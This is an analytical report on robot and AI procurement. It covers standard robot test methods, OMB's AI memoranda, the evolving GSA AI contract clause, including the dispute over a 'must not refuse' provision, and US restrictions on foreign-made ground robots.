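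This was a reasonable choice for bomb disposal, because the police clear people away before the robot goes in. A hospital corridor or a railway station is full of people, and a robot that climbs stairs well may be more dangerous there than one that can't climb them. The tests also don't limit what the owner does with the machine. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to kill a gunman. *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2016) mentions the killing in its report that ASTM was doubling the set of tests.

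Most of the method would still work for safety. An administrator could count how often a robot stops within half a metre of a dummy as easily as how often it climbs a staircase. The pass mark would have to be much stricter, because three failures in 30 are tolerable when a robot is climbing stairs but not when a person is in its way.

### Tests for four-legged and humanoid robots

Some of the old tests carry over to robots with legs. In *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, Norton (2025), who chairs ASTM's robotics committee, F45, lists E54's tests of mobility, dexterity, sensors, endurance and mapping as applicable to humanoids. Other tests don't carry over, such as the usual ISO procedure for checking how precisely an industrial arm returns to the same point. It gave inconsistent results on a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, probably because a balancing robot never stands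 quite still.

The same test may give different results in different places. Norton cites an experiment in which two laboratories tried to run the same five learned controllers in the same way and got results that differed by about 20%. NIST's promise that buyers can compare scores from any test site may therefore be harder to keep for learned controllers than it was for remote-controlled machines.

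Legged robots also need tests that E54 never had, especially for falling. ASTM began work on one in June 2023 because no standard existed, according to ASTM International's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023). *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) reports a trial of a version of the draft on a four-legged Unitree Go2. A 500-gram steel ball on a pendulum swung into the robot's body, always from the same height and with the robot's feet in the same place. The ball still struck a slightly different spot each time because the controller kept shifting the body. This may well be the most useful of the new tests for a public buyer, since a robot that falls over when someone bumps into it is a hazard whatever its task.

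In April 2026 NIST proposed a set of basic tasks for humanoids, most of them adapted from its earlier tests. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* describes them as the minimum a buyer would expect of a commercial humanoid. NIST will give the test apparatus free to some American manufacturers, which can run the tests themselves. Aaron Prather of ASTM welcomed the plan and said there was no agreed way to measure what humanoids can do, according to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026).

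The proposal would give buyers less information about individual robots than the old programme did. Bomb squads could see each named robot's scores, but NIST now plans to publish combined results that show the state of the art, under agreements that protect the manufacturers. A public buyer could still get individual scores by requiring bidders to submit their own results, preferably from a test site that the bidders don't run.

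China has gone further by setting pass marks. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They require a robot to grasp rigid objects at least 90% of the time and fragile ones 85% of the time, and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. The speed limit is easy to check, but a grasping test is unreliable if it has few attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would succeed at least nine times in 38% of ten-attempt tests.

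### The gap in purchase-grade certification

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (June 2026) names certification that buyers can rely on as one of five gaps in the standards. The others are data governance, AI reliability, workplace safety, and the ability of robots from different makers to work together. The list is based on a July 2025 workshop in Singapore with more than 140 industry representatives. ASTM develops standards, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the diagnosis fits the evidence from NIST's programme.

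The white paper mainly objects to one-time certification, arguing that a single test isn't enough for a system that keeps learning. It also says that buyers cannot tell "hobby-grade" robots from "industrial-safe" ones, and that a controller with 95% accuracy in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field. It cites no study for those numbers, so a buyer shouldn't rely on them, although some drop in the field is plausible.

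They recommend checks throughout the robot's life, black-box recorders, and an independent safety monitor outside the neural network. They would also limit each certificate to a particular setting, such as a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock. NIST's three lane widths are a simple version of that idea, because passing in the wide lane does not show that a robot can pass in the narrow one.

Testing robots one at a time can also miss problems that appear when several work together. In 2018, robots from different manufacturers blocked one another in the corridors of Changi General Hospital in Singapore because they had no common way to communicate. The white paper attributes part of this problem to purchasing, since buyers often order robots individually without asking whether they can work with those already in the building. Singapore has since published a standard, which tenders can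 cite, for how robots exchange data with lifts and doors.

In June 2026, ASTM launched F50, a committee on AI in manufacturing, to develop test methods for the five gaps. A buyer who wants a humanoid before those methods exist can combine the E54 tests for ability with the draft push test, and keep a human supervisor beside the robot at first. Singapore's driverless shuttles similarly carry a safety operator until they meet the national standard.

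## US civilian agencies: the rules and contract clause for buying AI

Police and rescue teams could use standard tests when buying robots because NIST had spent years developing those tests. US civilian agencies that buy AI, whether a chatbot or a robot, follow more general rules written mainly for software. The White House budget office tells agencies what to do before they use or buy AI. The GSA, which issued the 1965 car standards, has written a contract clause that binds suppliers.

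### What the budget office requires of agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs federal agencies through memoranda. In April 2025 it issued M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. Both exempt national security systems, which include weapons.

M-25-21 reserves its strictest duties for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the physical movement of robots. The presumption depends on what the AI does, so it applies whether a language model or some other technique controls the robot.

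A Veterans Affairs hospital that buys a robot to carry linen would have duties under M-25-21, even though the FDA doesn't regulate the robot. The hospital must test the robot in conditions close to those on the wards before using it. It must also write an impact assessment covering the robot's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible harm and the cost. Someone who didn't work on the project must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk, much as under MIL-STD-882.

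Once the robot is in use, the hospital has to monitor it for declining performance, train the staff who oversee it and make sure a person can intervene. Where practicable, the system should have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a high-impact system should also have a way to appeal. This suits decisions such as refusing a benefit, but it does little for a nurse whose foot the robot has broken.

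OMB sets no numerical requirements for these duties, such as how many trials the hospital must run or how quickly the robot must stop. It also doesn't refer the hospital to a laboratory that could determine those numbers. What counts as a fail-safe is especially unclear for a humanoid, because it falls over when somebody cuts the power.

An agency can also avoid the duties in several ways. It can document why a listed use is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive a duty that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, though the agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency meets certain conditions, such as letting people choose whether to take part where possible. That condition is hard to meet in a hospital corridor, where visitors encounter the robot without choosing to.

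Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the duties to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The public evidence on whether they did so comes mostly from their own yearly inventories of AI uses. One entry in GSA's inventory, for example, describes a pre-deployment tool for sorting the 20 to 50 documents in each purchase file. For high-impact uses, agencies also state whether they have done the testing and the impact assessment, but the inventories don't show how well a system performed. The agencies are reporting on their own compliance, and the defence suppliers' cybersecurity scores are a reason to be cautious about such reports.

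M-25-22 applies the duties to purchasing. For tenders issued since autumn 2025, an agency should tell bidders when it expects a high-impact use, and the contract must give the agency what it needs to comply, such as access for testing and monitoring. The contract should also protect the agency from depending on one supplier, stop the supplier from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, and require notice before the supplier adds new AI features. OMB left the wording to each agency, so robot makers could face incompatible terms on small orders. A common clause would avoid this.

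### The March 2026 draft

The GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers and prices. On 6 March 2026 the GSA proposed clause 552.239-7001 for these contracts. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It used a 2022 law's definition of an AI system, which includes any tool that relies wholly or partly on machine learning, except common commercial products such as word processors. The clause would have covered a robot with a learned controller even if the robot contained no language model.

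The supplier had to report any confirmed or suspected incident to the buyer and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of discovering it. It then had to send daily updates until the problem was resolved. After a security incident that involved government data, it had to keep the logs for at least 90 days.

However, an injury alone would probably not have counted as an incident. The draft used the definition in a 2014 law on federal information security, which is explained in *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Fox Rothschild. The law defines an incident as an event that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates the law, security policies or rules on acceptable use. A supplier would have had to report a hacker steering a robot into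 a nurse, but probably not a robot hitting the nurse because its controller misjudged the distance, since no information would be in danger. An agency could argue that the collision broke workplace safety law and was therefore a "violation of law", but a supplier would have good grounds to disagree because the statute is about information security.

The testing terms were stronger. The government could test the system at any time, as deployed for government users and with its own benchmarks, and the supplier had to provide tools to automate the tests. The government could also keep its benchmarks secret, which makes it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass them. Automated testing suits a chatbot, since a computer can send it ten thousand questions overnight. With a robot, an agency could replay recorded camera images to the controller and check whether it sends a stop command when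 a person appears. This would catch some faults with little effort, but it wouldn't show whether the robot stops in time on a wet floor.

Suppliers quickly objected to how much the draft covered, as in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) from the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government. The GSA postponed the clause to a later update of the Schedule and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

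### A buyer that wanted fewer refusals

Public buyers can also use contract terms to remove a supplier's safeguards. Under the March draft, the government would have had a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose, and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The supplier would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

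The GSA published its draft AI clause during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and federal agencies were then ordered to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to lift two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

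The Pentagon argued that the law and the military's own rules already determine what it may do, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over operations. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will not refuse halfway through a mission. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon has a point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. But requiring that use be lawful is a weak safeguard where the law does not yet address the technology, as is the case for most AI-driven robots.

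The draft would also have mattered for robots, because it defined the system's outputs to include "any other output or action produced by the AI System". Suppose a manufacturer programs its robot never to lift a person, or never to exceed walking pace in a crowd. If no law requires these limits, they are discretionary policies, and an agency could have argued that the robot must not refuse orders because of them. A court might have read the provision more narrowly, because the clause was mostly about data, but manufacturers would still have had reason to worry.

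The GSA dropped the provision in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes its removal and the immediate reaction to the first draft. The break with Anthropic did not last on the civilian side either. In September the GSA was still offering agencies Claude for $1 per user, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

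### From all AI to language models

The second draft of the clause, published on 17 June 2026, applied only when a large language model processes government data and is not incidental to the purchase, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The GSA narrowed the clause, as suppliers had asked, without giving up much that the White House wanted. A presidential order from July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles" (truthfulness and ideological neutrality). OMB's memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, told agencies to put those principles into their contracts. Neither document concerned robots, so a clause limited to language models was enough to carry out both.

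Suppliers also gained protection for their trade secrets and for data and intellectual property they owned before the contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government now had to give written notice and time to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the change from a ban on foreign AI to risk-based screening of foreign ownership, but still wanted a phased start and less paperwork for small firms (PSC, 2026).

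Much of the remaining opposition was about flow-down. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the duties reached developers, operators and integrators who might have no contract with the government. BSA, the software industry's association, told the GSA that its members cannot "flow up" requirements to the companies that develop the models. A small firm that builds a product on a large developer's model has little power to change that developer's terms. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule.

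The GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and adopted a principle close to Nvidia's. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, describe the final text. The table shows how some of the main terms changed.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
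| Who must comply besides the main contractor | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening by risk | Screening by risk, with exceptions for fully open models |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
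| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the system | All reasonable costs in some cases | Capped | At most 25% of the order |

Most changes favoured suppliers, but the one on suspension favoured the government. An agency can now stop using the language model without showing that anything is wrong with it. If a robot needs the model to move, the agency can therefore stop the robot after an accident while the cause is still unknown. Any robot buyer would find this power useful.

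The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 through a class deviation, which lets the GSA depart from its published regulations before formally rewriting them. In memo RGO-2026-01, GSA (2026) explains that its contracting officers could use such texts immediately, had to use them from the effective date, and may choose whether to add them to existing contracts. A deviation stays in force until the GSA withdraws it or completes the formal rulemaking, which includes another round of public comment. The clause is therefore binding on new contracts but fairly easy to change, so robot makers planning several years ahead can't be sure its terms will last.

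### What the supplier owes after signing

The clause's most useful part for robots is its rules on model changes. Before it replaces a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor while the old one still runs. The agency gets at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. In a blog post for private technology buyers, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company withdraws the model, the supplier only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it exists.

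Fifteen days may be enough to test a chatbot, but a robot needs physical trials. In the period's roughly 11 working days, one robot making 30 attempts an hour for eight hours a day can complete about 2,640 attempts at a single task. By the 3/*n* rule, a record with no failures would put the failure rate below about 1 in 880. The 30-day window has about 21 working days, which would lower that limit to about 1 in 1,700. An agency with several test robots could make more attempts, but one that wants to test stopping, stairs and doorways would have to divide the attempts among those tasks.

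The supplier must also tell the agency within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its output more biased, or degrades its performance. The notice describes the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and the harm it found. As Zava notes, the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency may already be using the new version when it learns of it. This delay is more hazardous with a 66 kg machine than with office software.

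For systems that act on their own, the clause requires a summary of the recorded intermediate actions, available through a documented software interface. Under the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". After a collision, it might show that a robot received an order to fetch a trolley and planned a route through the waiting room. It need not include what the cameras saw or how hard the motors pushed, so it provides only part of what a black box recorder would. A supplier that cannot produce the summary when it wins the contract may develop the feature on a best-effort basis.

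Under the final text, the government may still run automated assessments of the deployed model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, but the supplier now has to make only best efforts to provide the tools. The GSA's regulations may not require a supplier to sign a formal certification unless a federal statute allows it. This may be why the final text calls for written documentation that government data has been deleted, whereas the March draft required suppliers to "certify" the deletion in writing. The same rule could prevent the GSA from requiring a signed safety certificate from a robot manufacturer, though the agency could still ask for test results.

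Most of the public argument was about politics and data, and hardly any was about physical safety. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". Tillipman called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, was still concerned that the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows exactly what that means. A clause that asked for a "safe" robot would have the same problem.

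There is early but thin evidence that private buyers may copy the structure. In one blog post, Zava recommends asking for the evaluation window, the right to test and the records of actions when renewing a commercial contract, but warns readers that they don't have the GSA's bargaining power. Spillover would fit the model, since a supplier that has already set up parallel access to two versions for the government can offer it to another customer at little extra cost.

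### Would the clause cover a robot?

The final text applies to purchases of language models, chatbots, agentic systems (which carry out tasks with some independence), AI-enabled office tools and "similar systems". The clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. It does not apply if the supplier uses the model only internally. These conditions give different results for four kinds of robot.

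| Robot | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linen cart with a learned controller and no language model | No | It has no language model |
| Four-legged robot that uses a language model to turn spoken orders into a plan | Very probably | The model is a material feature, and the orders are government data |
| Humanoid run by a vision-language-action model | Unclear | The model builds on a language model but produces movements |
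| Any robot whose manufacturer uses a chatbot only to write the manual | No | The use is internal to the supplier |

The third case will probably become the most common. The GSA's March draft defined a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses to prompts. A vision-language-action model responds with motor commands, so a supplier could argue that it falls outside the definition. An agency could reply that the robot is an agentic system and that images of the agency's wards are government data. The final text also excludes technical system-level information from the outputs it protects, so the supplier could argue that it may keep the motor logs to itself. A contracting officer can avoid much of the dispute by stating in the order that the clause applies to the robot's controller.

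The linen cart and the four-legged robot can both break someone's ankle, and OMB presumes both to be high-impact. But the GSA's terms on model changes and testing would apply only to the one that understands speech. The June draft therefore removed most of the clause's potential benefit for robot safety, probably unintentionally. Suppliers wanted relief from a rule that covered every product with some machine learning, and narrowing the rule also affected robots.

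The final clause does not require suppliers to report an injury in itself. The 72-hour deadline now applies to a material violation of the clause, which mostly protects data, and hitting a pedestrian doesn't violate it. The closest requirement is the seven-day notice of a harmful model change. Suppose that an update on 1 March makes a robot pass closer to people, that the robot injures a visitor on 10 March, and that on 10 April the supplier traces the injury to the update. The notice is due on 17 April, more than five weeks after the injury. If the cause was a worn brake or a flaw present from the start, no notice is due.

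An agency can close this gap with a term in its own order. The term could require the supplier to report, within 24 hours, any contact that injures a person and any fall by the robot near a person, along with the software version and operating hours. The supplier would often learn of such events through its remote connection to the robot before the agency's head office did. The GSA's clause doesn't prevent such a term, but the contracting officer has to think to include it.

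### What NIST asked for when it bought a humanoid

In June 2026 NIST sought to buy a humanoid robot for research at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. *NIST Solicitation for Humanoid Robot with Software/API and Training* (2026), from the bid-tracking site Govly, summarizes the requirements. The robot had to have two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, and be able to walk, handle objects, keep its balance and get up after a fall. NIST also asked for software that lets its researchers program the robot and record its data. It would not accept prototypes or refurbished machines. The supplier had to deliver within six months, provide at least a year's warranty and train staff in operation, maintenance and troubleshooting.

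The summary contains no safety test, ISO standard or duty to report accidents. NIST planned to judge the bids on technical capability, past performance and price. The requirement most closely related to safety is that the robot can get up after a fall, but this ability can also be a hazard, since a robot that rises by itself can hit a person bending over it.

NIST had good reasons for this. It was buying one robot for a laboratory with some of the country's best robot testers, partly to work out what a test should look like. A strict term would have put off bidders for a single machine, as the spillover model predicts. But an ordinary agency, such as a post office or a museum, could use the notice as a template and get the same robot without the staff who know how to handle it.

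The notice also shows that a robot contract may bind a reseller rather than the manufacturer. NIST reserved the purchase for small businesses and let them offer another company's robot if they could prove the manufacturer had authorised them. Such a reseller may never have seen the controller's code. A duty to report faults would then have to flow down to the manufacturer, possibly in another country. The GSA's clause would not apply, because memo RGO-2026-01 covers only the GSA's own contracting offices and NIST ran this purchase itself.

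### The push to buy off the shelf

The Trump administration has also told agencies to prefer products that are already on the market, and OMB's 2026 memorandum M-26-12 is part of this push. Congress wrote a preference for commercial products into law in 1994, the year of the Perry memorandum, for much the same reasons. Buying robots off the shelf also has a safety advantage, because private customers have already found some of their faults. A model that has worked in private warehouses for two years is probably safer than one built to a ministry's specification and used nowhere else.

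Commercial purchasing rules also limit what an agency may demand. It should generally use terms customary in the market and rely on the supplier's own quality checks, and it needs special approval for terms that conflict with commercial practice. In a mature market, such as lifts, customary terms include inspections and safety certificates. The market for humanoid robots has hardly any customary terms yet, so an agency that follows market practice will ask for very little. If the GSA had bought cars this way in 1965, it would have bought them without dual brakes or collapsible steering columns, because that was how manufacturers sold them.

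Off-the-shelf buying can still help a term to spread. If agencies buy the same model as everyone else, any improvement the manufacturer makes to win the order also reaches private customers. The preference for off-the-shelf products therefore does more harm to terms that concern the contract, such as incident reports, than to terms that concern the product. As long as at least a few manufacturers already comply, an agency can ask for an off-the-shelf robot that meets the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 or has passed the draft push test, and then choose among the machines that qualify.

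### Cities that share their terms

City governments have less bargaining power than federal agencies, so some share purchasing documents. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, now includes hundreds of public agencies, most of them local. It publishes templates for its members, including a fact sheet for suppliers to describe an AI system's training data, intended use, performance and known limits, and a vendor agreement with standard contract terms for AI. The fact sheet has the same strengths and weaknesses as the hospitals' MDS2 questionnaire. The templates are voluntary and suit software better than machines. A city buying a patrol robot could start from them, but it would have to add questions about falls, emergency stops and remote control, and a duty to report injuries.

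## US restrictions on foreign-made robots

Agencies and cities can set terms only in their own contracts, but the strongest American measure on robots so far also affects private customers. It applies based on where a robot is made and does not require robots to behave safely. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended its Covered List to foreign-produced ground robots. The list names communications equipment that the government considers a threat to national security or to the safety of Americans. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list can't get it. New foreign models of humanoids, four-legged robots and mobile warehouse robots therefore need an exception from the Pentagon to enter the American market.

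The FCC had no say in the decision. By law, it changes the list only when national security agencies send it a formal finding, and a group of agencies convened by the White House did so on 27 July. The FCC (2026) issued its notice the next day, and it took effect immediately. The GSA's AI clause, by contrast, went through two drafts and more than seven months of argument with suppliers.

### Which robots the listing covers

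K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot is on the list only if it meets every part of the definition. The robot must move on the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation. AI model weights count as software even if they run on a remote server.

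These thresholds are low. A Bluetooth link can be enough, and a cable also counts as a connection. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are covered if they meet the definition. According to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the agency said in August that automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts common in factories, may also meet it.

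The definition excludes cars and other connected vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. NHTSA already regulates the safety of cars, the FDA regulates medical devices, and ISO 10218 covers the safety of fixed robot arms in factories. The robots it does cover are mostly those with the least complete safety standards, such as humanoids and four-legged inspection robots.

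The restrictions affect only new models. Shops can keep selling any model that the FCC authorized before 28 July, and owners can keep using it, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). A robot that was already in a warehouse but not yet authorized on that date cannot go on sale.

### A purchasing test for the whole market

The definition of "foreign-produced" comes from government purchasing rules. A robot counts as foreign if it would not qualify as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American Act, the 1933 law that favours American goods in federal purchases. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, notes that the FCC's list had never before used a trade-law standard in this way.

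To qualify, a product has to pass two tests. The manufacturer must make it in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% for goods delivered from 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70% for 2029, but the purchasing regulation itself says 75%.)

Suppose a firm in Ohio assembles a humanoid robot from $20,000 worth of components, $12,000 of it American. The American share is 60%, so the robot is "foreign-produced" even though it was assembled in Ohio. The table shows the firm's attempts to make the robot qualify as domestic.

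| Change to the robot | American components | All components | Share | Result until 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $20,000 | 60.0% | Foreign |
| Replaces a $1,500 foreign battery with an American one at the same price | $13,500 | $20,000 | 67.5% | Domestic |
| Then adds a foreign laser scanner for $1,000 | $13,500 | $21,000 | 64.3% | Foreign |
| Adds an American scanner for $1,000 instead | $14,500 | $21,000 | 69.0% | Domestic |

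None of the four versions would pass in 2029. The last two rows show how the test can unintentionally affect safety. A scanner that cuts the motor when someone comes too close is a safeguard that buyers should want, but a foreign one could put the robot over the threshold and off the market. A firm close to the threshold would have a reason to leave the scanner out or wait for an American supplier.

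The test doesn't cover falls, collisions or safety testing, so a humanoid that falls onto people would pass if enough of its parts were American, and a robot built in Germany would fail even if it were certified to every relevant ISO standard. China is the main target, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026), but the definition names no country and gives no credit for parts from allies. The Pentagon's purchasing rules do credit components from countries with which it has defence agreements, so in this respect they are less strict than the test for selling a robot lawn mower.

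The rule also became stricter when the FCC applied it to the wider market. In federal purchasing, the Buy American Act works mostly as a price preference, so a foreign product can still win if it is much cheaper. Under the FCC's listing, a robot that fails the rule is barred whatever its price. The listing does not affect purchases by federal agencies, according to the FCC's fact sheet. A federal laboratory could therefore still buy a new foreign humanoid, subject to the ordinary preference for American goods, but a private hospital or a city transit authority could not.

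The government took a definition from its purchasing rules and applied it to everyone else. This spillover differs from the one in the model of a firm choosing between one product line and two, in which the manufacturer decides it is cheaper to build every robot to the government's terms. The government did something similar with cars after 1966, when the new regulator turned much of the GSA's purchasing list into national standards. But the GSA's list contained crash tests and belt strengths, while the purchasing rules for robots offered only a calculation of where the parts come from. If the government had already had a tested safety specification for the robots it buys, a regulator could have adopted it nearly as fast, though under a different law, since the FCC's list deals with communications equipment and national security.

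The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, from which the robot definition borrows, offered a narrower model. It bars vehicles and parts linked to China or Russia, with the software ban starting in model year 2027 and the hardware ban in model year 2030. The GSA had also moved toward narrower limits, replacing the ban on foreign AI in its first draft clause with screening by risk. Robot makers in allied countries got neither a phase-in nor an exemption.

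### Approval by the Pentagon

A manufacturer whose robot fails the test can ask the Pentagon for a conditional approval, which exempts one product or a class of products. The Department of Homeland Security can also grant these approvals for drones and internet routers, but only the Pentagon can grant them for robots. Applications must arrive by 1 January 2028. A company that misses the deadline can no longer get a conditional approval, according to Sidley.

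The deadline for applying falls a year before the Buy American threshold rises, so some firms could learn too late that they need approval. A company with an American share of 70% needs no approval in 2027 and has no reason to apply. If it releases a new model with the same share in 2029, that model will count as foreign and the deadline will have passed.

Applicants for approval must name their owners and manufacturing sites, list the robot's parts and where they come from, and give the countries where they designed the robot and its onboard software. They must also submit a dated plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for new jobs, factory space and investment. A company officer must certify the application, and the company then files quarterly reports that the Pentagon can compare with the plan. The Pentagon can end the approval and bar the company from applying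 again, and its decisions are final. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026) warns applicants to expect follow-up questions from officials.

The disclosures have some value for security because an official who knows who owns a company and where it writes its software can better judge whether a foreign government could force it to open a back door. But K&L Gates expects the process to depend more on commitments to manufacture in America than on a technical audit of the robot. None of the requirements Sidley describes concerns how the robot behaves near people.

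The Pentagon has more influence here than any contract would give it, because an approval covers a product's sales to everyone and the holder must already file quarterly reports. If the Pentagon asked for injuries, falls near people and operating hours in those reports, it would learn about accidents in private warehouses and homes. The reports would cover only approved foreign models, not American ones, but no other American rule on these robots comes as close to collecting this information. The Pentagon would have to want the information, though, and the approval process exists for other purposes.

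### The Blue UAS list

The FCC had already restricted foreign-made drones in a similar way, then used a military purchasing list to reopen part of the civilian market. On 22 December 2025 it added all new foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), the ban was too broad, and about two weeks later the FCC exempted products that meet the Buy American standard and those on the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) Cleared List, which contains drones, components and software that the Pentagon has vetted for its own buyers.

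A drone that the Pentagon had cleared for soldiers could therefore also be sold to farmers and surveyors as a new model. This is one of the clearest cases of a public buyer's approval affecting private sales, though it had that effect only because a regulator had banned the alternatives. The two listings now differ in several ways.

| | Drones | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Date of listing | 22 December 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
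| Products that meet the Buy American test | Exempt until 1 January 2028 | Never on the list |
| List of products cleared in advance | Blue UAS, until 1 January 2028 | None |
| Who can approve other products | Pentagon or Department of Homeland Security | Pentagon only |
| Foreign components sold separately | Critical ones are covered | Not covered |
| Permission to keep updating older models | Came a month later | Came the same day |

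The robot rules are better for American manufacturers, who don't have to worry about an exemption expiring. They are worse for a company in Japan or South Korea that wants an outside check of its product. A list like Blue UAS would let it submit a robot once and then sell it widely, but without one it has to negotiate an approval, including a plan to build factories in America.

A cleared list for ground robots would also be a good place for safety requirements. Drones and ground robots need different tests, but the Pentagon could require every robot on the list to have taken NIST's mobility tests and, if it has legs, the draft push test for legged robots, and publish the scores. If the list were vetted only for cybersecurity, buyers might mistake it for a general seal of approval. A hospital might assume, for example, that a robot cleared by the Pentagon had been tested for how it stops.

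### Bills to ban government purchases

Because the FCC's listing does not restrict federal purchases, members of Congress have tried to restrict them separately. The American Security Robotics Act would generally bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from adversary countries, including China. Two other bills share the name GUARD Act but would do quite different things.

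The first stands for "Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment". The House of Representatives included it as section 163 of its defence bill for 2027, which it passed on 22 July 2026, six days before the FCC's notice. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2026), the section would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, shows that the section's title in the House bill also covers the use of such robots. The section exempts assistive medical devices and industrial robots permanently installed in controlled manufacturing environments.

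The bill regulates only where the robots come from, despite the word "unregulated" in its name. It is narrower than the FCC's listing in most respects. It leaves out four-legged and wheeled robots, covers only adversaries' products, and has no effect on private customers. Cleary Trade Watch expects it to make little difference, because the Pentagon already restricts purchases from China in other ways.

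The second bill concerns access to the whole American market. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), a draft dated 28 May 2026, uses the same FCC list. It comes from John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who has campaigned for tougher rules on Chinese technology. The draft covers humanoids and four-legged robots produced or provided by certain foreign companies, and the software designed to control them. An American company's robot built from mostly American parts but run on a Chinese supplier's software could therefore pass the Buy American test and might still come under the draft. Wheeled robots are not covered. The FCC's listing two months later achieved much of the bill's purpose without a vote.

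The military ban no longer appears in its earlier place in the compromise that House and Senate negotiators reached in December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text dated 8 December, contains nothing on humanoids in its procurement title, which ends at section 155, or in its title on research and testing. The ban may still survive, because negotiators can move a provision to another part of a defence bill, such as its rules on acquisition, or fold it into a broader restriction. A robot supplier to the Pentagon would need to check the later titles before drawing a conclusion.

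Even if all these bans became law, buyers would learn little from them about safety. Fewer suppliers would also bid for public contracts, which would make it harder for agencies to insist on demanding safety terms.

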